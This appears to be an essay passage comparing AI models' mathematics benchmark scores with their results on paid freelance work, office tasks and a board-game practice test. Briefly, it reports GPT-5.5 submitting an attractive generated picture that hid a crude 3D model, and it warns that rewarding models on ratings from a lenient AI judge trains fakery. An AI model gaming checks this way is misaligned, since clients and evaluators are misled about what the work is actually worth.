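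The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best score when the test came out in October 2025 was 2.5%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1% as the top score in July. Some of the increase comes from the scaffold, the software the models worked in. The three newer models had a stronger scaffold, with a second agent that criticized each draft before submission.

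Two of these models also have scores on the corrected version of FrontierMath's Tier 4: about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Fable 5. The gap between Fable 5's 88% there and its 15.8% on paid work mostly reflects how hard each set of tasks is, so it is weak evidence that the model is brilliant at mathematics and poor at paid work.

The gap between the two models is more informative. On Tier 4, Fable 5's odds of success were about 7.3 to 1 and GPT-5.5's were 3 to 1, a ratio of 2.4. The same calculation for the RLI gives a ratio of 2.8. If the two tests had equal slopes, these ratios would correspond to nearly the same difference in capability under the ECI formula. In this case at least, the mathematics scores were a good guide to which model would do better at freelance work and by how much.

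Two models are too few to establish that higher mathematics scores go with more completed paid work, and an earlier model did not fit that pattern. Gemini 3 Pro set FrontierMath records in late 2025 but completed only 1.25% of the RLI projects, while the older Grok 4 completed 2.08%. However, the difference is only between three projects and five, so it could easily be chance.

The failures on the RLI have little in common with an error in a proof. One client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone in place of the emerald-cut one. Fable 5's version was far better than earlier attempts, but the prongs still looked unprofessional. On an architectural job, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to supply an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude and untextured.

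A judge has to open the 3D file to catch that, and AI judges are bad at it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older models. The judge rated 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects as acceptable, almost three times the share that human judges accepted. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could still help track progress. But a company that rewarded a model for high ratings from such a judge would partly be training it to produce fake pictures. In mathematics, checking work with an answer key or Lean makes this kind of faking much harder.

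On the RLI, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed increased. Models could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours. In contrast, Alexander Wei's comparison of mathematics tests by solving time suggests that tasks get harder as they take people longer.

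### One model across several kinds of office work

AI models have done better on GDPval, an OpenAI test, than on the RLI. GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in most GDPval comparisons. OpenAI published no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026).

An independent testing firm, Artificial Analysis (2026), ran its own version and compared Astra with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's overall ECI was four points higher than Sol's.

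| Test | Kind of work | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench v4.0 | Tasks at a computer's command line | 40% | 59% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Business workflows | 60% | 69% |
| GDP.pdf | Reasoning over professional documents | 27% | 31% |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 72% | 68% |
| AA-Briefcase | Projects lasting several weeks | baseline | about 90 Elo points higher |
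| GDPval-AA v2 | Tasks from 44 occupations | baseline | about 45 Elo points lower |

The difference between two Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess, can be converted into a win rate. A lead of 90 points means winning about 63% of direct comparisons, and a deficit of 45 means winning about 44%. So the model with the record mathematics score was better than its predecessor at most of this work and a little worse at some of it.

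The GDPval result may reflect effort more than ability. Astra took an average of 24 turns per task, while Sol took 45 and Fable 5.1 took 60. On the long projects, Astra's analysis improved, but judges preferred the presentation of Sol's work. A mathematics test that checks only the final answer gives no marks for thoroughness or presentation.

The standard for accepting work matters in software too. FrontierCode 2.0, which the company Cognition launched in October 2026, measures whether a project's maintainer would merge the AI's change, a stricter standard than passing a set of tests. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%, in the comparison Anthropic published with the model in November.

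Even a perfect score on these tests would not be the same as doing a job, because an employee often has to find out what the task is. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the RLI, GDPval and a third test, APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

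In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer models and reached much the same conclusion. None of the six, including the two at the top of its own index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

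Specialist work is no easier for AI models. The best model scored 12% on GDPx, a test released in November 2026 that covers 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, *GDPx*, 2026). That figure will probably soon be out of date, because scores on a new benchmark usually start low when its makers choose tasks that current models fail.

### Learning from practice

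People also get better at a job by doing it. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether models improve with practice by having them play *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure board game, repeatedly. The game is mostly text on cards, so difficulty interpreting images should not hold a model back, and few models are likely to have been trained on good advice about it. A model may keep notes between games, and its score is the number of objectives it completes, out of 21.

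In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, Ou and Burnham reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over up to 30 games. The models managed fatigue poorly. Fatigue removes cards from a player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lasted about 7.7 rounds a day, compared with 5.3 for random play and about 15 for an expert. Both models also kept returning to similar decks instead of using the practice games to try others.

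By mid-2026, GPT-5.5 was solving about three quarters of the corrected Tier 4 problems, but excellent results in mathematics were at that time almost no use for predicting whether a model could learn a new game.

The finding held for only a few months. In October, *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's page of reports by that researcher, noted that Astra had scored perfectly on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card, but Epoch AI banned it so that the test would measure more than one trick. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the best models now score higher on average than the median person and occasionally match the top human.

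A model may score high without learning from practice, because it started out better. Epoch AI therefore compares runs of ten games, in which only the last two count, with runs of two games. With the extra practice, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives in one setting, and other frontier models completed two or three more. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games.

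The comparison with people is rough. Only 13 people completed the experiment, and Epoch AI measured their learning as the difference between their first two games and their last two. The participants knew that the early games did not count, so this method may overstate how much they learned, and the models may be even closer to people than the headline suggests.

### Is ability uneven or becoming general?

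The mathematician Daniel Litt argued on an Epoch AI podcast in January 2026 that models' ability varies widely even within mathematics. He said they were better than he was at proving certain inequalities, where they could experiment with code and had plenty of training data. In algebraic geometry, they mostly looked for a similar result in the literature and added a step or two. Litt suggested thinking of a model as one more mathematician, with strengths and blind spots. There were only a few leading models, and they solved much the same problems, so together they lacked the variety of a research community.

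He also described a skill that models lacked altogether. A mathematician who meets a new kind of object will "make friends with it" by working through examples for months until some intuition develops. A model could read the paper that defined the object, but developing that intuition would require training a new model.

Litt predicted that AI would solve no Millennium problem on its own within ten years, and expected at most one to be solved at all. Within ten months, AI had helped to settle two. The second forecast has failed, but the first may survive on a strict reading because people guided both efforts. OpenAI's October results also covered many fields, including group theory and number theory, so AI's performance across mathematics looks less uneven than it did in January. The gains on EBR-bench suggest that a model can learn something new from its own notes without further training,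 though a board game that takes a few hours is very different from months of work with a new mathematical object.

None of this shows that ability is even across subjects, but Litt thought the main obstacle to mathematical research, as everywhere else, was that models could not do any task that takes a person six months. He would not be surprised to see good mathematical research once they could do software projects of that size. If he is right, a model that overcomes this obstacle in mathematics should soon improve at other long tasks.

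The argument that AI ability is becoming general relies on how quickly weaknesses disappear. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty, though they still win no more than 20% at the hardest. In ARC-AGI-3, a player must work out how unfamiliar game-like environments behave. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that Astra solved levels in fewer actions than people needed. Its total score was 99.9% with one scaffold and 62.7% with the standard one, so its ability to learn still depended heavily on the software around it.

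The broadest evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Readers can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

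METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, the kind on which mathematics and software have led. It doesn't show how fast models are improving on tasks where nobody has written down what a good result looks like. The RLI suggests that a clear specification is not enough for a model to succeed. Its clients supplied written briefs and reference files, and Fable 5 still fell short on about five projects in six. On those projects, the model had no quick and reliable way to tell, for example, that a ring looked poorly made.
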